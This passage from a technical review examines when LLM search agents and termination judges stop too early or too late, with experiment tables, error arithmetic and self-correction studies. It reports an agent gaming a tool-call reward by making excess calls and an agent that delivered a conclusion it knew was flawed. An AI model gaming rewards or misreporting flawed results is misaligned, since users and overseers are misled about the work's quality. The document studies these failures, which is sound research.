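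Xu and colleagues instead measure how much the final answer depended on the search. They compute the probability of the agent's answer twice, once with the full record of reasoning and search results and once with only the original question and image. If removing the record lowers the average token probability by less than 15%, the run receives a small penalty. The drop was 66% for a question about a 2025 plane crash and 11.7% for a picture of a totem pole, which the model could recognize without help.

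They compared this method, TAR, with other rewards on 4,236 questions about images, using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Questions with a search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 55.2 | 95.5 |
| TAR | 55.6 | 75.9 |
| MMSearch-R1's 0.9 discount | 53.7 | 45.3 |
| Direct penalty | 50.2 | 23.5 |
| SlimSearcher | 42.0 | 19.2 |

The direct penalty left the agent less accurate than it had been before reinforcement learning, when it scored 52.7%. *SlimSearcher* (2026) compares each successful run with the most efficient successful one, much as Tang and colleagues do, and it lost the most accuracy in this comparison. TAR avoided a fifth of the searches without losing accuracy. The simple discount avoided more than half of the searches but lost 1.5 points of accuracy, and a developer whose searches are expensive might prefer it.

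TAR's test of dependence is also rough. Xu and colleagues checked it by having the model answer again with and without the record. Even among runs that TAR would penalize, removing the record lowered accuracy by 55 to 60 percentage points on average, so many of the penalized searches had been useful. Because TAR scores the record as a whole, it cannot identify which of several searches was unnecessary, so it teaches an agent more about whether to search than about when to stop.

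### Rewarding more searches

Some tasks call for the opposite incentive. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains agents for long searches, where they may have to try many wordings before finding the right page. It adds a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward for each tool call, up to 15% after 30 calls. A wrong answer gets no bonus, so the agent cannot increase its reward just by making more calls.

Without such a condition, an agent can make far more calls than it needs. In an experiment with chemistry tools, *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded an agent for making the required calls and did not penalize extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and 97% of its runs used up the budget without giving an answer. When the reward also included the share of calls that were needed, the number of calls per question came within 0.1 of the correct number, and every run ended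 with an answer.

*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) rewards correct answers for the share of the search budget left unused, but gives this reward less weight on questions the agent often gets wrong. The agent therefore learns to save searches mainly on questions it usually gets right.

These rewards do little to teach an agent to give up. Tang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues penalize searches only in runs that end with a correct answer, and Sun and colleagues add 0.025 to the reward for each search in a run that never reaches one. When a question has no answer, searching therefore incurs no penalty under the first two methods and slightly raises the reward under the third. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching makes models less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable, and that unnecessary searching is more pronounced in reasoning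 models and deep research systems.

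## Stopping too early or too late

In a premature exit, a termination judge ends a run before the system can answer correctly, even though a later round would have made that possible. In a late exit, it continues the run after the system can already answer correctly. A judge that does well when tested on separate states can still end many runs at the wrong time, because in use its own decisions determine which states a run reaches.

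### The first false stop ends the run

Suppose the evidence for a question stays insufficient for four rounds, and the judge wrongly returns "stop" for 10% of insufficient states. On a test of separate states, it classifies 90% of them correctly. In a live run, it has to be right four times in a row. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^4 = 0.34,$$

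so 34% of runs end early.

| False-stop rate per state | 1 insufficient round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 59% | 83% |

To end fewer than 5% of runs early over four insufficient rounds, a judge needs a false-stop rate below about 1.3% per round. If each hop adds one insufficient round, a judge with a 10% rate ends 19% of two-hop runs early and 34% of four-hop runs.

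The share of runs that end early also depends on whether the judge's errors on the same question are correlated. If the judge is wrong in either all or none of a question's insufficient rounds, 10% of runs end early. If it is never wrong in more than one of them, 40% do. Testing the judge on separate states gives a 10% error rate in both cases, so developers have to run the loop to find out which is closer to the truth.

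### When a wrong "continue" repeats

For late exits, correlated errors make things worse. Suppose the evidence is complete after round two, the round cap is ten, and the judge wrongly returns "continue" for 30% of complete states, close to the rate for S2G-RAG's judge. If the errors are independent, most runs stop one round late at worst. The average waste is

$$0.3 + 0.3^2 + \dots + 0.3^8 \approx 0.43$$

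rounds per question.

Now suppose the judge makes the same error every time on 30% of questions and none on the rest. The questions it gets wrong run all eight remaining rounds, so the average waste is 2.4 rounds per question, more than five times as much as with the previous judge, even though both misclassify 30% of complete states.

A judge is likely to repeat an error when the state hardly changes between rounds. If the part of S2G-RAG that selects sentences drops the one sentence the judge needs, the judge will keep returning "insufficient" until the run reaches the cap, no matter how often the search finds the right page. A developer can detect the problem by counting runs that end at the cap even though the evidence was complete several rounds earlier.

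### Search-R1's late exits

Luo's August 2026 study measured late exits in Search-R1 and then tested whether a judge could prevent them. The first part, an audit of 200 HotpotQA questions, used a separate prompt to produce an answer before each search. This audit supplied the accuracy figures for each search budget.

Search-R1 made 523 searches. Before 143 of them (27.3%), a separate prompt had already given the correct answer. Those 143 searches came from 70 questions. Search-R1 still finished with the right answer on 60 of the questions, so the extra searches wasted only time and money. On the other ten, its final answer was wrong. The additional text may have misled the model in some of the ten, but the final answers also came from a different prompt, which could explain others.

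Luo's oracle reached an exact match of 51.5%, compared with 46.5% for Search-R1, by correctly answering ten questions that Search-R1 got wrong. For 97 questions, no state produced a correct answer, so changing the stopping time alone could not have helped. A second oracle stopped early only on questions that Search-R1 answered correctly. It removed 131 searches, a quarter of the total, without changing accuracy.

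Some of the early correct answers came from memory, so a developer who wants every answer to be based on retrieved text would count fewer of the 143 searches as unnecessary.

### Better ranking, fewer correct answers

Luo first trained a judge to make a plain stop-or-continue decision. On the Core200 diagnostic test, training raised the judge's average precision at ranking stopping points from 0.732 to 0.828. When the judge controlled the loop, however, exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, and the average number of searches per question fell from 2.64 to 1.43.

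Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, but a run stops when a score passes the threshold, which was zero in this test. Suppose two good stopping points score 2 and 1, and two bad ones score −1 and −2. Adding 3 to every score leaves the order perfect, but every state then passes the threshold, so every run stops at its first state. A higher threshold might have fixed Luo's judge without retraining.

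Pooling states from many questions lets a judge achieve high average precision by scoring easy questions above hard ones, even if its scores don't distinguish round two from round four of the same question. But in a live run, the ranking of rounds within one question is what matters.

Training the judge to also list missing facts, as in S2G-RAG, made it less likely to stop. Wrong stops fell from 99 to 24, and those Luo counted as premature fell from 18 to 4. Exact match recovered to 35.5%, with 2.39 searches per question. That score was only 1.5 points higher than the same model's without training, a difference that could be due to chance.

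### The test on 800 questions

For the main test, Luo trained a judge with the same kind of output on 3,009 states from 900 questions. The judge's score was the difference between the log probabilities of "true" and "false" in the field for whether the evidence is sufficient. Using 100 validation questions, Luo chose the threshold that caught the most good stopping points, provided that it produced at least ten stops and at least 90% of them were right.

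The resulting threshold was about 7.9, so a run could stop only when the judge gave "true" roughly 2,600 times the probability of "false". Luo then finalized the judge, the threshold and the criteria for success before running the system on 800 new HotpotQA questions.

| | Search-R1 alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 44.875 | 44.25 |
| Total searches | 2,081 | 2,004 |
| Searches per question | 2.60 | 2.51 |

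The judge saved 77 searches (3.7%) and lowered accuracy by 0.625 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy ran from a 1.25-point loss to no change, which is within the two-point loss Luo had decided in advance to accept.

The judge stopped 69 runs early. In 42 of them, an immediate answer was correct, which Luo calls a safe stop. The other 27 stops, or 39%, were unsafe. Of all the states that passed the threshold, 62% were good stopping points, compared with 91% in validation.

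### How the results fit together

Accuracy fell only slightly despite the high share of unsafe stops because the judge rarely stopped a search early. The 27 unsafe stops make up 39% of early stops but only 3.4% of the 800 questions. Six questions changed from right to wrong, and these are the clear premature exits. One changed from wrong to right, for a net loss of five right answers. In most of the other unsafe stops, Search-R1 would have answered wrongly even if it had kept searching, so stopping saved searches without losing a right answer.

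Those stops are still a problem for users, because stopping early implies that the evidence is sufficient, and an immediate answer would be wrong in about four cases out of ten. The judge's early stops were better than random, since 61% of them were safe, while Search-R1 answered only 45% of all questions correctly. But a program that displayed "evidence complete" beside each early answer would mislead many people.

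The fall from 0.91 to 0.62 is less surprising than it looks because the validation figure comes from only eleven stops, ten of them correct. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 62% to 98%. Luo also chose the threshold because it passed the 90% test, and trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The new questions seem to have been harder too, since Search-R1 alone answered 53% of the validation questions correctly.

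Training again improved the ranking of states but did not make the judge safe. Luo used the test data to find, in hindsight, a threshold at which 90% of stops would have been right. With that threshold, the judge would have caught only 0.57% of the good stopping points, about three out of more than 500.

The savings are also small compared with what was possible. The judge stopped safely on only 42 of the 294 questions where it could have. Its early stops saved about 1.1 searches each, while the second oracle in the audit saved 2.2 per early stop. If the judge runs once before every proposed search, it runs about 27 times for each search it saves. Luo did not measure this computation and does not claim that the system used less computation overall. Luo also did not compare the judge with a slightly lower round cap, which might have saved as many searches without a second model.

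### Four measurements

Luo recommends that studies of stopping report four measurements, because each can hide a problem that another reveals:

1. How often the system can reach a correct answer, and how much an oracle could gain by changing only the stopping time. If the oracle gains almost nothing, no judge is worth training.
2. How well the judge ranks states. This shows whether training taught it anything about good stopping points.
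3. What happens when the first crossing ends each run, with safe and unsafe stops counted by question. This reveals false stops that matter little in a test of separate states but end real runs.
4. Answer quality together with all the costs, including searches, tokens, waiting time and the judge's own computation.

The third measurement often takes little extra compute. If a researcher has recorded full runs with an answer at every round, a program can apply the judge's scores afterwards and find where each run would have stopped. This works for a judge that only stops runs early, as Luo's does. Measuring a judge that also changes the next query requires live runs, because its decisions lead to states that the recording doesn't contain.

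### Formal definitions for agent runs

Tasks other than question answering often have no reference answer to compare with each step, so researchers look for stopping failures in the logs of finished runs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two such failures. Its system turns a log into a graph of steps and calls a language model to check conditions on the graph.

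Premature termination occurs when

$$\neg\,\text{goalMet}(\text{output}_{\text{last}},\, \text{endReq}(H)).$$

$H$ is the whole history of the run. The function endReq extracts the finishing conditions from the instructions, including any required parts of the answer, such as an explanation. The function goalMet checks whether the last output meets them.

Termination miss occurs when

$$\exists\, n_f \in N_{\text{output}} : |N_{\text{post}}| > 0 \,\wedge\, \text{continued}(n_f, N_{\text{post}}).$$

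Here, $n_f$ is a step that gives a final answer, and $N_{\text{post}}$ is the set of the agent's steps after it. The function `continued` checks whether those steps contain further reasoning or tool calls. The formula describes an agent that keeps working after giving its answer.

These definitions cover different cases from premature and late exits in a retrieval loop. On the question about the Earl of Exeter's grandfather, a system that stops one hop early and names the father has given a complete answer in the required form, so goalMet may well return true. But stopping with a correct answer that lacks a required explanation counts as premature termination. The definition applies regardless of what ended the run, so it also covers runs cut off by a round cap.

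Termination miss is narrower than late exit. Search-R1 made 143 searches when it could already have answered correctly, but none would count as termination misses because it had not yet written a final answer. Identifying these searches required a separate prompt at every step, which ordinary logs don't include.

Models also have trouble applying such definitions. Bi and colleagues tested their system on 303 runs into which they had inserted failures of ten types. The system included the right type among its findings in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a model that read the whole log at once. They inserted the types in roughly equal numbers, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how common each one is in practice.

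### How often agents stop at the wrong time

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 logs from seven multi-agent systems. They defined 14 types of failure by hand and had OpenAI's o1 model label the logs. Premature termination made up 6.2% of the failures. Being "unaware of termination conditions", which can lead agents to continue unnecessarily, made up 12.4%, and repeating completed steps made up 15.7%.

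The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all labelled failures, not of runs. Stopping too soon accounts for 6.2% of the labelled failures in these systems, and missing the point at which to stop accounts for about twice as many. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a January 2026 paper on a different system, reports nearly the same percentages for its own logs, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

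The labels also separate failures that a designer of stopping rules would group together. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, one agent could end a conversation without the agreement of the agent playing the chief executive. Cemri and colleagues classed this as disobeying a role. Giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success. When an agent approves faulty work and the run ends, the label may instead be "incorrect verification", which accounted for 9.1% of failures.

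Most of those logs came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on programming and mathematics tasks. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) later studied newer models on longer tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They ran eight combinations of model and agent program on 100 scientific research tasks each. Another agent, running Claude Opus 5, inspected the logs, code and reports and found premature termination in 129 of the 800 runs (16.1%).

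| Model | Agent program | Runs that stopped early, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Claude Code | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | Codex | 44 |

The other three models together stopped early in 32 of 300 runs. Qwen3.7-Max used the same program as the two Claude models and stopped early more than three times as often, so the model seems to matter. GPT-5 mini's rate is harder to interpret because no other model ran in Codex. Fei and colleagues warn that labels for this group of failures are less reliable than those for other groups, because they require judging what the agent should have done next.

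The 16.1% cannot be compared directly with the earlier 6.2% because the denominators differ. The 16.1% is 129 cases of premature termination out of 800 runs, but those cases make up only 1.0% of the 12,712 failures labelled in the runs.

In a much more frequent failure with a similar effect, the agent found a serious flaw while reviewing its own work and then delivered the conclusion unchanged. This happened in 82.5% of the runs. In one chemistry run, Opus 4.8 noted that a control result was zero by construction, which made its main comparison partly circular, but still reported the comparison as its headline result. The agent judged its work correctly, but the program didn't use that judgment to decide whether to continue. Fei and colleagues suggest that the surrounding system could refuse the report until the result or the claim changes.

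They also describe a run in which Qwen3.7-Max failed to stop in time. The agent built a simulation and obtained a usable finding, then decided that its measure was flawed and wrote a second version. That version ran too slowly, and the agent was still simplifying it when the run ended after about 27 minutes. It delivered nothing, although it had a defensible result from the first simulation.

### What a wrong ending reveals about the cause

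How a run ended does not by itself show what went wrong. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, the agent wrongly declared the task complete in 58.3% of failed runs and used up the interaction budget in the other 41.7%. Making the judge stricter would not necessarily help in the first group, nor would raising the cap in the second.

*Trace2World* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps, does not treat reaching the cap on rounds as proof that the cap was too low. It first checks that each task can be completed within the cap. It then separates runs that repeat a useless action, such as pressing a button that has no effect, from runs that wander without progress. More rounds would do little to help the first kind.

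Premature endings also have different causes. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) divides the category used by Cemri and colleagues into three. The agent may have never asked for a fact it needed, asked without getting it, or obtained everything and then failed to act. For the Lost Gravity question, these would be never searching for Mack Rides, searching without finding the right page, and finding the country but not giving it as the answer. A stricter judge could help with the first, while the second might need another source and the third a new attempt at the answer.

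Sometimes the decisive error comes long before the end of a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 runs by coding agents, restarting them from different points to estimate their chance of still succeeding. The step that lost the task came, at the median, 28% of the way through, and it was never the last step. By the time those agents submitted their work or reached the cap, a judge that could only stop or continue the run could do little to save it, though one that could return it to an earlier stage might have done more.

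Less evidence is available on how well the leading models of late 2026 decide when to stop. *RoboQuest* (2026) traces the failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on physical tasks that require an agent to search and inspect. It groups bad stopping decisions with misread evidence under wrong decisions, so it doesn't establish how often bad stopping decisions caused the failures.

### Spreading an error allowance over the rounds

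Each round adds another chance of a false stop, so a developer can limit the total chance and divide it among the rounds. If the limit is 10% over four rounds, each round can have a false-stop rate of 2.5%. The total cannot exceed 10% even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one false stop is never greater than the sum of the chances for each round.

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds a stopping method on this idea using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of possible answers with a chosen minimum chance of containing the right one. The technique sets its thresholds using calibration questions with known answers.

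After each round, their system, MiCP, has the model answer the question 15 times and groups answers with similar meanings. If group $j$ contains a share $f_j$ of the $M$ answers, the normalized entropy, which is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_j f_j \log f_j.$$

Groups of 12, 2 and 1 answers give 0.23. The run stops if the entropy is below that round's threshold.

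To set the threshold for round $t$, the method takes the calibration questions that are still running and for which no correct answer has appeared. It chooses a value that only a share $\alpha_t$ of them fall below. That share is the false-stop rate for the round. The rates must satisfy

$$\sum_t u_t\,\alpha_t \le u\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the total error rate the developer accepts, $u_t$ is the share of questions still running in round $t$ that have no correct answer yet, and $u$ is the share for which no correct answer ever appears.

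Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the model never produces a correct answer for 40% of questions, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If the shares without a correct answer are 60%, 50% and 40% in three successive rounds, an equal rate of about 2.7% per round reaches that limit. The developer could also choose 1%, 3% and 4.75%, which is stricter in the first round. Zhou and colleagues try many such divisions on 300 separate questions and keep the one with the best balance of speed and correct stops.

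The other 6 percentage points of the 10% cover a different error. When the run ends, the system returns every sufficiently common answer group from any round, and this filter may remove a correct answer that the model rarely gave. A correct answer appears for 60% of questions, and the calibration limits this error to at most 10% of those.

The paper calibrates its stopping thresholds on entropy, but its description of live use stops the run when the largest group's share is at or above the threshold. Entropy falls as agreement rises, so an implementation has to compare the run's entropy with the threshold and stop when it is at or below it.

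### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the returned set contains the correct answer if the model produced it in any round. If the model never produced it, the set contains the label "Can't Answer". The system adds that label only after the last round, so stopping earlier on an unanswerable question counts as an error. The guarantee doesn't cover any single answer in the set or ensure that the model will find the correct one.

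It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new question could have come in any order from the same source. A developer who calibrates on two-hop questions and then receives four-hop questions loses the guarantee. Changing the model, the search engine or the document collection can have the same effect. Luo's validation and test questions seem to have differed in difficulty. If they did, conformal thresholds set on the validation questions would have carried no guarantee on the test questions.

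Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. With MuSiQue's mix of hop counts, a system could reach 90% coverage overall while covering 98% of two-hop questions, 90% of three-hop questions and only 66% of four-hop questions. Zhou and colleagues note that a guarantee for each group would need separate calibration.

In their tests, coverage met the target for nearly all error rates and datasets, but the sets were often large. The table gives averages over target error rates from 5% to 25%, with at most three rounds.

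| Model and dataset | Average rounds | Average answers in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 1.78 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, HotpotQA | 2.56 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MuSiQue | 2.71 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 2.50 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MuSiQue | 2.87 | 19.6 |

A set of 43 answers contains most of what the model sampled and is of little use to someone who asked for one answer. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the method saved less than half a round per question but needed 15 answers in every round. A stronger model would probably give more consistent answers and smaller sets, but Zhou and colleagues tested only these two models and the older Gemma-2-9B.

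The method also does not directly limit the share of early stops that are wrong, which is the risk Luo measured. In the example above, it allows false stops on up to 4% of all questions. If the system stopped early on 8.6% of questions, as Luo's judge did, the guarantee would still hold even if nearly half of those stops came before any correct answer had appeared.

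## Errors carried from one round to the next

Even when a termination judge stops a run at a sensible point, the answer can be wrong because the state contains a mistake from an earlier round. Every later round may do its own work correctly and only make the wrong answer look better supported.

### One wrong fact in three rounds

Suppose a loop is asked "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" and, like Algorithm 5, passes the model's written output to the next round but not the pages it was based on. The first search finds the right page, which gives Belfast as the place of death, but the model writes Dublin.

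| Round | Model's output | Support in that round's documents | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Giles died in Dublin | None: the page names Belfast | Which country is Dublin in? |
| 2 | Dublin is in Ireland | Yes | What is the currency of Ireland? |
| 3 | Ireland uses the euro | Yes | None |

The judge receives three sentences that fit together, the last of which names a currency. The second and third are true, and the pages from rounds two and three confirm them. Those pages are not about Giles, so further searches along this line will not contradict the first sentence.

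Stronger models can make carried-over errors harder to detect. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), strong models often reason consistently from an early mistake, which leads judges to accept the result, whereas weak models more often contradict themselves.

The search engine can also return documents on the wrong subject round after round. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a run in which twelve rounds returned 60 results but only 28 different documents. The agent reworded its query in very different ways, but the same passages on a neighbouring topic kept coming back.

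*QREF* (2026) compared 300 search runs. Of the 41 runs without a batch of ineffective queries, 26.8% ended with a correct answer, versus 6.2% of the 259 runs with at least one such batch. Ineffective queries may not have caused the whole difference, since hard questions produce both ineffective queries and wrong answers, and longer runs have more chances to include an ineffective batch.

### Distractors, lost evidence and overwritten answers

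Later rounds can also do harm when every statement in the state is true. These problems need different remedies from a carried error:

| Problem | Sign in the log | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carried error | A claim's own source does not support it | Return to the round that produced the claim |
| Distractors | The retrieved text contains the answer, but the output does not | Keep only the relevant passages |
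| Lost evidence | A summary omits a fact from an early round | Store exact quotations outside the summary |
| Overwritten answer | The answer changes although no new evidence arrived | Require evidence for a change |

Distractors are irrelevant documents that accumulate alongside the useful ones. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, even though the context still contained all the relevant information.

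In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,243 failed runs by eight open models and marked the decision that established each failure. In 25% of the runs, the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word. Only 22.8% of the failures came from never finding the key evidence. Agents that searched more had fewer failures of that type, but they more often mishandled candidate answers or ignored a condition in the question. The sample includes only failures that annotators could explain from the log, so the percentages may differ for failures in general.

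Many agent systems limit the context by replacing older text with a summary, which is called compaction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that this can introduce new errors just when the agent has little budget left to find them. In *T1* (2026), which trained agents to work in a command line, a configuration mistake made 98.3% of full summaries fail. The program then kept only a short fragment of the history, so agents repeated finished work and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A stricter judge or a penalty for long runs would not have fixed the configuration mistake.

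### The arithmetic of a chain

If a question needs five steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently, it completes the chain with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$. Suppose a judge now checks every step, catches 60% of the errors and allows one retry, which is also right 90% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.954,$$

and the chain with probability $0.954^5 = 0.79$.

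The benefit grows with the length of the chain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the number of steps at which the success rate falls below $s$, given a step accuracy of $p$:

$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil.$$

For $s = 0.5$, this is 7 steps at 90% and 15 steps at 95.4%.

The 79% figure assumes that the judge never rejects a right answer. If it rejects a share $f$ of them, and each retry is right 90% of the time, each step's probability of success falls by $0.09f$. At $f = 0.2$, the chain's success rate falls to 72%. At $f = 0.6$, the judge rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, and the chain's success rate is back to 59%.

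Shared mistakes reduce the gain in two ways. The judge catches fewer errors because it makes the same ones, and the retry fails more often because the model repeats a step that is hard for it. Let $c$ be the share of errors the judge catches and $r$ the chance that a retry after an error is right. Each step then succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1cr$.

| Errors caught ($c$) | Retry right ($r$) | One step | Five steps |
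|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 95.4% | 79% |
| 60% | 20% | 91.2% | 63% |
| 30% | 20% | 90.6% | 61% |
| 0% | Any | 90.0% | 59% |

The judge in the second row is as good as in the first, but most of the gain is lost. In a retrieval loop, sending the same query to the same search engine returns the same pages, so $r$ may be low unless the retry changes something.

### Errors that lead to more errors

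These calculations also assume that a mistake in one step does not change the odds of a mistake in the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

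Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier errors affect later answers by replacing the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They measured whether the model updated the running total correctly at turn 100, regardless of whether the previous total was correct. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, removing the history helped.

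Reasoning may protect a model less from earlier errors when each round repeats the same question, because the model can then repeat its last answer, which it can't do when it has to compute a new total. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and then asked the question again. On spatial problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 37%. Gemini reasoned before answering, though with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

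Repeated mistakes also make a model more consistent, which can mislead a judge that relies on confidence or stability. With five copies of a wrong answer in the context, the average entropy of Gemma-2-9B's multiple-choice answers fell from 0.864 bits to 0.196. With ten copies, the model gave the same choice in all 50 samples, and nearly all of its wrong choices were the one repeated in the context.

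Unlike a retrieval loop, neither experiment supplied new documents. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly tested the case where documents are supplied in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026). They had four open models answer difficult questions from memory and kept the wrong answers. They then gave each wrong answer back to the model that produced it, presented as its own confident earlier reply, together with a fixed set of passages.

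When the passages contained the right answer, three of the models almost always corrected themselves, losing at most two points of accuracy compared with runs without the earlier reply. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model from Nvidia, lost 16.1 points. When the passages were on topic but contained neither the right answer nor the wrong one, 81.8% of the replies that committed to an answer repeated the old mistake. A carried error tends to create this second situation, because a query about Dublin returns pages that do not mention Giles.

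### Revising without new evidence

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether models can correct their own mistakes. A model answered a question, criticized its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, a program compared each answer with the reference answer and stopped the process at the first correct one. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer.

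| Model and test | First answer (%) | After two rounds, model decides (%) | Program stops at the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA without retrieval | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The two versions used the same models and the same kind of critique, so the difference in results came from the termination judge. Revision could only help with a perfect judge, but without one the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Luo's audit of Search-R1 found a few similar changes from right to wrong in a retrieval loop.

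Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH.$$

Automatic revision is riskier when a model's first answers are more accurate, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If revision spoils 5% of the right answers, it must repair more than 45% of the wrong ones to improve on 90% accuracy, compared with just over 5% to improve on 50% accuracy.

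Zhang tested 29 open models. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a set of yes/no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Revision can make many correct answers wrong even when it raises average accuracy substantially. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 it had got right, for a net gain of 25.5 points. In a loop where every answer feeds the next query, each of those 44 errors could misdirect the search.

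Revision works better when the model can check the answer directly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions. Such answers are hard to find but easy to check, and revision removed about two-thirds of the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, with no right answers spoiled, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 10.6% of all answers and spoiled 9.3%, so its accuracy barely changed.

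Checking can become less reliable with each round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models increasingly failed to recognize the correct answers still in the loop, although overall they corrected more answers than they made wrong.

### Going back or starting again

A search agent usually keeps working long after it has gone wrong. In the runs that Liang and colleagues studied, agents made an average of 16.7 tool calls after the decisive error, and 45.4% of all tool calls came after it.

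They also tested ways to recover from errors on 213 questions about recent events that the agent Kimi-K2.6 had failed. Starting again from the original question repaired 9.4% of the runs. Returning to just before the suspected error and asking the agent to reconsider carefully repaired only 5.6%, probably because the agent still had the text that had misled it. Returning to the same point with a specific diagnosis, written by GPT-5.5, repaired 17.4%. However, GPT-5.5 was told that the run had failed, whereas a live judge would have to determine this itself.

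A judge that can send a run back should either pass on what went wrong or clear the state and start again. But a wrong diagnosis can do harm. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without hints and 15.5% when it first had to locate the error.

Small models may do better when the prompt leaves out their failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that code models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more tasks by starting over than by repairing a failed program. Adding solutions to other tasks to the prompt did no harm, so the prompt's extra length was not the problem. The difference disappeared at 7 billion parameters.

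A group of agents that discuss their answers can also settle on an early mistake. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), new errors peaked in the second round, after the agents had read each other's answers. Fewer new errors appeared in later rounds, but in many discussions the agents failed to correct the old ones. A judge that took the lack of new errors as a sign of success would accept these uncorrected answers.

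### How independent is the judge?

The simplest way to make a judge more independent is to use the same model in a fresh context. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code changes and rate whether they were correct, then compared the ratings with software tests. The chance that a change that passed the tests was rated higher than one that failed was 0.99 when the change appeared in a new conversation, 0.92 when it appeared as the model's own previous reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Letting the models reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

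*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a similar gap in error correction. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from elsewhere. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

A model judging its own answer in a fresh context has no sign that it wrote the answer, but it still has the same gaps in knowledge. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models on questions about medical images. The judges worked in fresh contexts but still accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At the low end of that range, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own.

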